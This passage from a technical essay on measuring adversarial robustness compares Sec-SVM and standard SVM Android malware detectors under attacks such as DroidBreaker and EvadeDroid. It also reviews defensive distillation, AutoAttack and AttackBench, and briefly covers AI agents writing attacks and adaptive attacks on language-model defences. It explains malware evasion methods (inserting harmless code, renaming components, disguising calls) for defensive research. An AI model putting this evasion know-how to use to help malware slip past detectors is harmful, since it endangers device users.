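With perfect knowledge, DroidBreaker evaded both the standard SVM and Sec-SVM on all 100 apps. The detectors trained on apps from 2014 to 2017, and the attacked apps dated from 2018, so a random split can't explain Sec-SVM's failure.

#### The same defence, three different gains

The experiment also shows how much Sec-SVM's apparent gain depends on the attack. These are the average numbers of changed features:

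| Attack | Standard SVM | Sec-SVM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Copied code, changes the attack planned for | 5.0 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Copied code, changes that actually occurred | 20.7 | 26.6 | 1.3 |

The small edits needed to change no more features than the 2017 attack on the vectors did when Scano and colleagues ran it on the same detectors. Their ratio of 6.2 is also close to the original study's 7.5, although the 7.5 was for a drop in detection to 60% rather than an average. So the gain in feature space was real, and it holds when a careful attacker alters real apps.

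When attackers insert copied code, its side effects outweigh Sec-SVM's gain. The code comes in large pieces, so both attacks add far more features than they need. The attack against the standard SVM changed about 21 features when one would have been enough, and the attack against Sec-SVM changed only about 6 more.

For small edits, the number of changed features is a fair guide to the number of edits, so Sec-SVM forces the attacker to make about six edits instead of one. But software makes these edits automatically, and the altered apps grew by only 0.17% on average. Six edits would be a serious obstacle if each took a day's work or had a substantial chance of breaking the app, but there was little sign of either in the tests.

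DroidBreaker also calls into question Pierazzi and colleagues' view that it is generally infeasible to compute side effects exactly in advance. Scano and colleagues record which features each edit switches on or off, and for Drebin they could do this by matching text strings. Adding up the weights of those features gives the edit's effect on the score, so the attacker can rank edits the way the 2017 attacker ranked features.

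Unlike ranking features, ranking edits can miss the smallest attack, because two edits may switch on the same feature and the second then gains nothing from that feature. The best set of edits may therefore not be made up of the individually best ones, so tests on real apps generally give an upper bound on the number of edits an attacker needs.

### Attackers who don't know the detector

Few malware authors have a detector's weights. *EvadeDroid* (Bostani and Moonsamy, 2021) considers an attacker who knows nothing about the detector and can only submit apps and see the result. The attack takes pieces of code from harmless apps that resemble malware. It inserts randomly chosen pieces into the malicious app, queries the detector after each attempt, and keeps the additions that help. It is limited to 20 queries and a 50% increase in the app's size.

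They compared it with four earlier attacks on the same detectors:

| Attack | Success against Drebin | Success against Sec-SVM | Average queries, Drebin | Average queries, Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes to features | 18.3% | 0.4% | 195 | 38 |
| Calls and permissions, chosen with a substitute model | 95.3% | 8.6% | 31 | 64 |
| Calls, chosen by a genetic search | 95.5% | 14.5% | 93 | 336 |
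| Pieces of harmless apps, no knowledge of the detector | 88.9% | 85.1% | 3 | 9 |
| Pieces of harmless apps, perfect knowledge | 99.6% | 94.3% | none | none |

The second and third rows contain the best evidence for Sec-SVM since 2017. Two attacks that evaded Drebin about 95% of the time evaded Sec-SVM less than 15% of the time, despite sending more queries. Both could make only a few kinds of small addition, which achieve little against a detector with even weights. The two attacks that insert larger pieces of code mostly succeeded against both detectors. Because attackers can choose their method, Sec-SVM's resistance to the weaker attacks helps only against those who don't switch to a stronger one.

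Sec-SVM did make Bostani and Moonsamy's own attack take two to three times as much work. The average number of queries rose from 3 to 9, the number of pieces of code inserted from 2 to 4, and the time per app from 210 seconds to 495. The extra queries could matter if a company charges for them or blocks customers who repeatedly submit slightly different versions of the same app. The inserted code hardly grew, from 15.5% to 16.4% of the app's size.

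These results have the same weakness as the earlier tests with copied code, because nobody compared the altered apps' behaviour in detail with that of the original malware. Bostani and Moonsamy did check 50 altered apps by installing them and simulating random use, and they report that most passed.

#### When the attacker prepares for the wrong detector

An attacker who can't send queries can still try a transfer attack. Only 25.5% of the apps that had fooled Drebin also fooled Sec-SVM, whereas 95.7% of those that had fooled Sec-SVM also fooled Drebin. This difference makes sense because an attack on the standard SVM can stop after using a few strings with large negative weights, which count for much less in Sec-SVM. An attack on Sec-SVM has to collect many signs of harmlessness, most of which probably count in the standard SVM too.

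The protection from transfer attacks varied with the training data. When Bostani and Moonsamy trained both detectors on 100,000 apps instead of 12,000, 58% of the apps altered by their own attack transferred from Drebin to Sec-SVM, compared with 23% for the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. The latter has perfect knowledge of Drebin and adds fewer superfluous features, which seem to be what lets an app evade a detector that the attacker didn't prepare for. The protection lasts only while the attacker doesn't suspect that Sec-SVM is in use, because one who does can train a Sec-SVM and prepare the apps against it.

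### Tests on newer apps

Scano and colleagues also tested Sec-SVM against attackers who could only send queries, using two collections of apps. With the first, they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 to 2017 and tested them on apps from 2018. With the second, they trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested on apps from 2020 to 2022. The table shows how many of 100 malicious apps evaded each detector within 40 queries.

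| Attack | Drebin, 2018 | Sec-SVM, 2018 | Drebin, 2020–2022 | Sec-SVM, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 84 | 89 | 31 | 33 |
| DroidBreaker | 94 | 96 | 96 | 95 |

Sec-SVM has no advantage in any of these comparisons. With only 100 apps per test, differences of a few apps give no reason to think it was easier to evade either. DroidBreaker reached all of its figures within 10 queries, except against Drebin on the newest apps, where its figure rose from 95 within 10 queries to 96 within 20.

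These tests couldn't have revealed a gain like the one in the white-box experiment. DroidBreaker was allowed up to 300 edits per app, and without the weights it used many of them. If an attacker makes hundreds of edits anyway, it hardly matters whether one or six would have been enough. The results show that Sec-SVM offers no useful protection against an attacker allowed that many edits, but not how it would perform under a tight limit.

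Many of the apps that evade detection through He and colleagues' attack would be useless to a criminal because they no longer behave as they did before. When Scano and colleagues tested the attack's output, only 56% of the apps kept their original behaviour, compared with 92% for DroidBreaker. If only apps that keep their behaviour count as successes, the attack's success rate on the 2018 apps falls from 89% to about 51% against Sec-SVM, and from 84% to about 48% against Drebin.

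Designing such an attack took He and colleagues about three months, though they didn't test it on Sec-SVM. They estimate that another attacker using it would only have to repeat the collection of possible additions now and then, which took them a week. After this preparation, an average successful attack on Drebin needed about 9 queries and just over four minutes. Sec-SVM can increase the work needed for each app, but not the development work, which an attacker can spread over any number of apps.

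#### Detection without an attack

The same study gives a better idea of what Sec-SVM costs when nobody attacks it. Here are the shares of unaltered malware detected, with Pierazzi and colleagues' results for comparison:

| Test | Standard SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, random split | 90% | 69% |
| Scano and colleagues, 10,000 features, apps from 2018 | 88% | 79% |
| Scano and colleagues, all features, apps from 2018 | 85% | 83% |
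| Scano and colleagues, all features, apps from 2020–2022 | 77% | 75% |

With all the features available, the loss was only about 2 percentage points. This fits the way the limits work, since training can more easily find substitutes for the heavily weighted features when it has more features to choose from. On the newest apps, however, 6% of Sec-SVM's alarms were false, compared with 2.3% of the standard SVM's.

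These figures provide no evidence that a detector with evenly spread weights ages better, even though losing any single feature should do it little harm. Ageing is a serious problem for Android detectors in general. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 years of apps, found that the long-term evolution of malware makes detectors less robust even without deliberate attacks on the classifier.

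### Could a defender limit the right features?

Sec-SVM allows stricter limits on features that are easy to change, but Pierazzi and colleagues used the same limit for every feature. Sec-SVM's designers could object to this, although they did the same in 2017. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a related method that does treat features differently. This method, SVM-CB, is a version of Drebin's classifier that restricts the weights of features whose usefulness is unstable over time.

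A detector would do best to rely on features that malware can't do without. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) studied malicious PDF files and called a feature conserved if an attacker can't change it without destroying the malicious behaviour. Defences designed around attacks on feature vectors did considerably better against real attacks once they took conserved features into account.

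Finding such features in Android apps is harder than it looked in 2017. Demontis and colleagues assumed that an attacker could hide features of an app's code but not of its manifest. DroidBreaker renames an app's components in both places without breaking the app, so component names are not conserved. It also disguises network addresses and suspicious calls. It adds permissions but doesn't remove them. A permission that the malware needs, such as the one to send text messages, is a better candidate, but harmless messaging apps request it too. The manifest-only detector of 2017 was built on a similar idea and caught significantly less malware than the others.

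#### Making additions useless

Even with a perfect set of conserved features, an attacker could still add signs of harmlessness. A monotonic classifier keeps this from working, because adding a feature can never lower its score. A linear detector is monotonic if none of its weights is negative, so a defender could get one from Sec-SVM's training procedure by setting every weight's lower limit to zero. The component in the worked example would then raise the app's score by 1.5 instead of lowering it by 3.5. No attack that only adds code could succeed, however many features it changed or however little effort it took.

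However, a monotonic detector can't use evidence that an app is harmless. If a harmless messaging app and a piece of malware request the same permissions and make the same suspicious calls, a standard SVM can separate them by what else the harmless app contains, but a monotonic detector has to find something suspicious that only the malware has. Pierazzi and colleagues report that when Incer and colleagues tested monotonic classifiers on Windows malware in 2018, the classifiers detected 13% less malware on average and raised many false alarms. Choosing suitable features also took considerable manual work.

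Attackers would have some options left against a monotonic detector. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest reversing their method by inserting a minimal piece of malicious code into a harmless app. The app's harmless features wouldn't help, since they can't lower the score, so the attacker would gain only by leaving out suspicious features that the malicious behaviour doesn't require. Disguising existing features, as DroidBreaker does, would still work, because hiding a feature with a positive weight lowers the score.

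A stronger version of Sec-SVM would therefore not count anything an attacker can add as evidence that an app is benign, and would rely little on anything an attacker can hide. Only an experiment could show whether the remaining evidence would be enough to detect malware at a tolerable rate of false alarms. A convincing test would use an attack like DroidBreaker, which can both add and disguise features, and would give it the detector's weights.

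## How should a gain in robustness be measured?

A defence makes a classifier more robust if it increases the minimum effort an attacker needs to evade it. Measuring that effort requires an attack strong enough to find the easiest evasion, and a unit that reflects the effort real attackers must make. The first tests of defensive distillation used attacks that were too weak. The first tests of Sec-SVM used an exact attack but measured effort by the number of features changed, which was the wrong unit. Since 2018 researchers have developed good ways to detect weak attacks, but few ways to detect a wrong unit.

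### Distances, success rates and curves

Defenders usually report either how many attacks succeed within a budget or the average minimum distance an input must be moved to cause an error. The guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* states the first measure more generally, as the average over inputs of the largest loss that any change within the budget can cause. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is the share of inputs the model gets wrong under attack. Cross-entropy loss is a poor choice here, because multiplying all the logits by 100 changes the loss without changing any answer.

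A security evaluation curve shows both measures. Its height at a given budget is the accuracy under attack, and the area under it is the average minimum distance, provided that inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack count as zero. In the earlier example of five malicious apps that need 2, 3, 5, 9 and 20 changes, the detection rate is 100% up to 2 changes, 80% up to 3, 60% up to 5, 40% up to 9 and 20% up to 20. The area is 2 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 1.6 + 2.2 = 7.8, which is also the average of the five numbers. The app that needs 20 changes contributes 4 of the 7.8, so a defence could raise the average a lot by protecting only that app.

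Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, object to judging attacks by their success rate at one budget or by the median distance, the budget at which half the attacks succeed. Neither number shows what happens at larger budgets. If an attack still fails when it is allowed to change almost anything, the attack is probably at fault, so the 2019 guide recommends extending the curve until every attack succeeds. The distillation tests stopped at 112 changed features, where the curve was still nearly flat.

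### Attacks can only overestimate robustness

An attack can't find a change smaller than the smallest one that works, so the average distance it finds is an upper bound on the average smallest distance. Its success rate within any budget is a lower bound on the rate the best possible attack would achieve. Any error in either measure therefore makes the defence look more robust than it is.

Measuring a gain in robustness means comparing two networks, and the attack may be weaker on one than on the other. Suppose the true average distance to the nearest misclassified input is 10 both with and without a defence. If an attack finds changes of size 12 on the ordinary network and 60 on the defended one, the defence appears to make evasion five times harder although it does nothing. An attack tuned for the defended network can instead understate the gain. Each measured size is only an upper bound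 on the true distance, so the ratio of the two is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true gain.

Failed attacks can also distort the average distance, whether the average leaves them out or counts them at the attack's limit. Suppose the smallest changes that fool the classifier on five images have sizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an attack finds the first two exactly but gives up on the other three at a limit of 10. The true average is 3, but averaging only the successes gives 1.5, and counting each failure as 10 gives 6.6.

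Both mistakes occur in real results. When Carlini and Wagner compared objectives for their attack on MNIST, the version based on probabilities found changes with an average L2 size of 2.93 for the hardest target classes, against 6.03 for the version based on logits. But the probability version succeeded on only 18% of the images, presumably the easier ones, while the logit version succeeded on all of them, so the averages make the less reliable attack look twice as good. Papernot and colleagues seem to have made the opposite mistake by including failures at the cut-off in their average for distilled networks. A tester can avoid both errors by reporting the number of failures alongside the curve, or by using the median if the attack succeeds on more than half the inputs.

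### What a proof can add

A certified distance is a lower bound: a proof that no smaller change can alter the answer. Combined with attacks, it gives a range for the gain:

certified distance with the defence / attack distance without it ≤ true gain ≤ attack distance with the defence / certified distance without it

For example, Weng and colleagues calculated certified distances for three-layer MNIST networks. Attacks on an ordinary network of that size found an average distance of 0.148, and the adversarially trained network had a certified distance of 0.173. If the networks and images are comparable, adversarial training raised the average distance by at least 17%, however strong the attack was. The distilled network's certified distance was 0.038, so the same calculation shows only that its average distance was at least 26% of the ordinary network's. This is not evidence of a gain, but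 it doesn't prove that distillation is a weak defence either.

Proofs of robustness were hard to obtain for the networks of 2015. Even in 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* reported that verifying modestly sized networks was often computationally intractable, and that the best unproven defences had far higher estimated robustness than the best proven ones. A proof also covers only the inputs it was carried out for, so each new image needs its own.

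Above all, a proof of robustness holds only for the distance measure it uses. Sec-SVM's weight limits guarantee that an attacker must change a certain number of features, and a simple calculation gives the exact minimum. Yet this evidence led to an overestimate of how well Sec-SVM would resist attackers who alter real apps.

### Would later tests have caught the errors?

The following table gives the likely verdict of each procedure had researchers applied it to the original claims.

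| Procedure | Distillation's weak attack | Sec-SVM's wrong unit |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs of masked gradients | Caught | Missed |
| Adaptive attack within the defender's stated limits | Caught | Missed |
| Checklist of 2019 | Caught | Question raised, not settled |
| AutoAttack | Caught | Missed |
| Indicators of attack failure | Caught | Missed |
| Comparison with the best of many attacks | Caught | Missed |
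| Certified distance | Claim left unproved | Missed |
| AI agents that write attacks | Probably caught | Missed unless the agent may alter real apps |

#### Signs of a masked gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access.
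- An attack with no limit on the size of its changes still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack found none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

The paper examines nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Their designers claimed, without proof, that they were robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on attackers being unable to use the model's gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

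One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Because the encoding changes in steps, it has no useful gradient. Buckman and colleagues proposed the encoding, combined it with adversarial training, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a direct attack. But adversarial examples made on another network reduced accuracy to 67%, so the weaker attacker did better. The new attack kept the encoding when it ran the network, but computed gradients as though the steps were smooth ramps. It reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

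Distilled networks showed the same warning sign in 2016, when Papernot and colleagues' label-only attack succeeded where the direct attack failed. Other signs on the list would have been less useful. The one-step attack and the saliency-map attack both failed, so comparing them would have revealed little, and random changes seldom fool a digit classifier. Removing the limit of 112 features would have been worth trying, but a failure would not have proved that the gradients were unusable, because the saliency-map attack can only turn MNIST pixels fully on and can fail for that reason alone.

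None of the five signs would have appeared with Sec-SVM. The attacker with full knowledge did best, larger budgets helped attackers, and enough changes always led to evasion.

#### Attacks designed for the defence

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defences whose developers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

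A test described as adaptive can still overstate a defence's robustness. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already undergone adaptive tests, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defences fail in general. In many of the original tests, researchers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one.

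Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, formed a hypothesis about what the original test had missed, and built an attack around it. When an attack failed, they revised it using what they had learned. Their final attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original tests, usually close to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. They stress that the loss must be consistent, meaning a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. Otherwise, even a perfect optimiser can miss an adversarial example. The logit version of the saliency-map attack seems to have had this fault, since it rejected some helpful changes.

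An adaptive attack of this kind eventually exposed the weakness of defensive distillation. Such attacks take skill and often a lot of preparation. In the 2018 case study, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them, which is one reason the 2019 guide recommends that defenders publish their code and trained models.

For Sec-SVM, however, the first test was already adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues tested each defence under the distance it claimed to resist, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* makes this a rule. An attack outside the stated limits may be useful research, but it doesn't count as breaking the defence. By that standard, nobody has broken Sec-SVM's guarantee, but the attacks on real apps showed that the guarantee limits the wrong quantity. The rule is fair to defenders, but it allows a test to be adaptive, honest and exact without measuring what a user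 of the detector would want to know.

#### The 2019 checklist

Papernot, who helped invent defensive distillation, and Carlini, who helped break it, both worked on the 2019 guide. Several items on its checklist would have exposed distillation's problem: changing the loss function where necessary, trying an attack without gradients, transferring high-confidence adversarial examples from a similar network, and never using the fast gradient sign method as the only attack. Another item is testing with parts of the defence removed, which would have shown that the soft labels weren't responsible for the apparent gain.

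The checklist is also the only procedure here that bears directly on Sec-SVM's error. Under it, a defence meant for security should "realistically" model some adversary, and researchers should justify any limit they place on the size of an attacker's changes. According to the guide, a change to malware need not be small, as long as the program evades the detector and still does its harm.

Still, this item doesn't settle how to measure robustness. Demontis and colleagues did describe an attacker, and the guide suggests counting changed entries when features are yes-or-no. A researcher could satisfy the item with a paragraph about Android malware and then measure robustness by counting changed features. The guide warns against following the list mechanically, and says that some useless defences would pass every item while some of the strongest known ones would not.

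#### A standard set of attacks

Good adaptive attacks take a lot of work to design. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a test that needs no tuning and runs four attacks on every image. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a new loss. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Square Attack makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, using the network's scores but not its gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

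The new loss, called the difference of logits ratio, is built to withstand inflated logits. In its untargeted form, for an image of class y, it is

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

With logits of 9, 5 and 1 for a correctly classified image, the loss is −(9 − 5)/(9 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves this loss unchanged but reduces the cross-entropy loss from about 0.018 to about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, which rounds to zero.

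Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. When they ran projected gradient descent with the cross-entropy loss, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack hardly worked. Dividing the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 was enough to make the gradient usable and the attack far more successful. This example isolates the error in the distillation tests, because the original and rescaled networks seem to differ enormously in robustness even though they classify every image identically.

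The table shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under each attack for that network and two others. The k-winners network, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its gradients erratic.

| Network | Originally reported | Cross-entropy | Logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
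| k-winners | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |

The results of the three gradient attacks differ by at most half a percentage point on the adversarially trained network but by 47 points on the k-winners network, where the attack without gradients does best. The combined figure is lower than that of any single attack because different attacks succeed on different images. Testers should therefore use the best attack for each image, as in the last column, not just the one with the best average.

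Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. In all but one case they found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. One MNIST network came with a proof of its robustness, which gives a rare chance to check the attacks themselves. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%, and the proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so the attacks could have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of images. Square Attack also beat the gradient attacks on this network. This warning sign accompanied useless defences, but it can also appear with one that works, so it is a reason to try a better attack before judging the defence.

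Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack also doesn't address Sec-SVM's error, since all four of its attacks make small numerical changes within a fixed distance.

#### Finding out why an attack failed

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, took a different approach and examined the attack's own progress. They defined six indicators, each of which detects one kind of failure:

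1. The gradient is zero, or the software can't compute it.
2. The loss jumps around when the input changes very slightly.
3. The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later input that wasn't one.
4. The loss was still improving when the attack stopped.
5. The result fools the copy that the attack was run on, but not the real target.
6. The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

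Pintor and colleagues found the third failure in the projected gradient descent code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

They also tested distillation again, on a distilled MNIST network of their own. These are its accuracies on 100 images:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent through the softmax | 95% |
| The same attack using the logits | 1% |
| AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack | 99% |
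| AutoAttack's logit-ratio attack | 0% |

The two attacks that went through the softmax triggered the first indicator, and also triggered the sixth on all ten images checked. This is direct evidence that automatic tests detect distillation's error. The gradient fails for the same reason as in the 2015 experiment, although that experiment used a different attack, the saliency-map attack.

The low accuracies are weaker evidence about distillation. Pintor and colleagues give the limit per pixel as 0.5 in their main text and 0.3 in an appendix. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then get much more than a tenth of the digits right. An accuracy near zero at that limit doesn't rule out a small gain at shorter distances. But the 95% can't be a valid measure of robustness at that limit, and this could have been worked out without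 a better attack.

One of the indicators would have been misleading on its own, because the distilled network's loss stayed constant and the attack therefore appeared to have converged. The common check that doubling the number of steps doesn't help can mislead in the same way. An attack with no gradient passes it because the input doesn't change, however many steps the attack takes.

AutoAttack's logit ratio is not always the better choice either. It left a detector that combines several SVMs with 20% accuracy, while the cross-entropy version left it with 2%. The detector gave the classes nearly equal scores on unusual inputs, so the ratio's denominator came close to zero. Pintor and colleagues reduced the k-winners network to 9% accuracy by averaging gradients over many slightly altered inputs, while AutoAttack's two gradient-descent attacks left 28% and 35% on the same images.

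They also ran the standard Drebin SVM through their indicators. Detection fell to 58% when the attacker could add 5 objects to an app and to 0% with 25, and no indicator was triggered. Sec-SVM is also linear and would presumably have triggered none either, because the indicators check whether the attack's optimisation worked, not how hard it is for a malware author to add 25 objects.

#### Comparing attacks with the best known result

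AttackBench addresses a related difficulty, that researchers usually compare a new attack with only a few others under settings of their own choice. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on the same image networks, with the same limit on the number of times each attack could query a network. For every image they kept the smallest change that any attack had found. An attack's score, its local optimality, is

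(ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the best curve)

Here ρ is the network's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best combined result reaches zero accuracy. Suppose the network gets all five test images right, and the smallest changes known to fool it are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Then ρε₀ is 5 and the best area is 3. An attack that finds changes of 2, 2, 4 and 5 and fails on the last image has an area of 3.6, so it scores (5 − 3.6)/(5 − 3) = 0.7. A perfect score is 1, and an attack that never succeeds within ε₀ gets 0.

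Cinà and colleagues found that only a few attacks clearly outperformed the rest, and that different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave quite different results. They also found five programming errors. The name of an attack therefore isn't enough to identify what was run.

On a distilled network, an attack that relied on the softmax would have scored close to zero when measured against one that used the logits. But the reference itself comes from attacks, so if all 102 attacks failed for the same reason, the best of them would still score 1. The query limit is meant to make the comparison between attacks fair, and it shouldn't become part of a defence's claim, since a real attacker may run the attack for longer.

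### Can machines take over the testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. Standard tools can still automate a good part of the process. For one of the thirteen, the k-winners network, AutoAttack reduced accuracy under attack from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%. AI agents that read a defence's code and write an attack for it could automate more.

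*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for such agents. In March 2025 the paper's agent defeated 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those taken from real research. With a stronger language model, it defeated 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. The gap between the two sets suggests that untidy research code caused much of the difficulty. Models have since become much better at programming, so current agents would probably defeat far more of the defences.

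An agent would likely defeat defensive distillation, though perhaps by recalling Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has been public for a decade. Automation would make it easier for defenders to test their own work before publishing it. But a single successful attack would still refute a claim of robustness, while any number of failed attacks would not prove it, since a better one might exist.

A gain in robustness is harder to measure when the goal is unclear. *Position* (2025), an essay on attacks against language models, argues that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but there is no formal test for a "harmful" answer. Measuring how much a defence degrades a model now means checking its general abilities rather than its accuracy on one task. Even robustness to small changes in images remains largely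 unsolved. Adaptive testing has also broken published defences of language models.

#### A recent defence that raises the number of queries

One defence shows why the unit of measurement has to be explicit. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for classifiers that people can only query over the internet. An attacker can estimate the classifier's gradient by sending slightly altered inputs and comparing the probabilities it returns. The defence alters those probabilities so that the estimated gradient points away from the true one. It never changes which class has the highest probability, and it limits how much the other probabilities change in total.

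Every input keeps its label, so every minimum distance stays the same, and by the usual definition the defence adds no robustness. It can, however, raise the number of queries an attacker needs, and Javeri and colleagues prove that it does so for some attacks under certain assumptions. A defender can charge for queries or limit them, but can't do the same for computing time on the attacker's own machine.

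They report that the defence also holds up against adaptive attacks, but they claim this only for attacks that use the returned probabilities. An attacker who uses only the labels gets the same information as before, and one who transfers adversarial examples from another model may need no queries. A fair measure would therefore plot attack success against the number of queries for the best attack of any kind, including these two. If label-only attacks need many more queries than attacks that use an undefended classifier's probabilities, the defence has value even though it doesn't change the decision boundary.

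### Choosing a unit for malware

For Sec-SVM, the equivalent of the minimum distance would be a minimum price:

the lowest total price of any set of edits after which the app still does what its author wants and the detector calls it benign

The attacker's effort should be measured per edit rather than per feature changed. Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek, had already assigned each feature its own level of effort, which is better than counting all features equally. But separate values for each feature cannot describe an edit that switches on thirteen features at once. If copying in one component takes one unit of effort, each feature would have to count as 1/13 of a unit, yet an attacker who needs only one of those features still has to make the whole edit.

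How to measure the effort of evasion depends on the attacker. Computing time hardly matters if the attacker's software alters an app in minutes. The chance that an edit breaks the app matters more, because each failure means another attempt. If the attacker can only query the detector, the number of queries may be the largest part of the effort. The months spent developing the software count for less, because the attacker can reuse it on many apps.

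Researchers can rarely express the attacker's costs in money, but they can report the components separately: edits, queries, time, and the share of altered apps that stop working. They can also let the attacker try several kinds of edit and, for each app, count the successful one that takes the least effort. Tests on real apps suggest that the kind of edit matters, since Sec-SVM's gain, measured in changed features, fell from about sixfold to 1.3-fold when the attacker switched from small edits to copied code. Such a search gives only an upper bound on the effort needed, because someone may think of an easier edit. Researchers should also report the detection rate on unaltered malware, with every detector set to the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise, a defence could seem more robust because it no longer detects the apps that are easiest to disguise.
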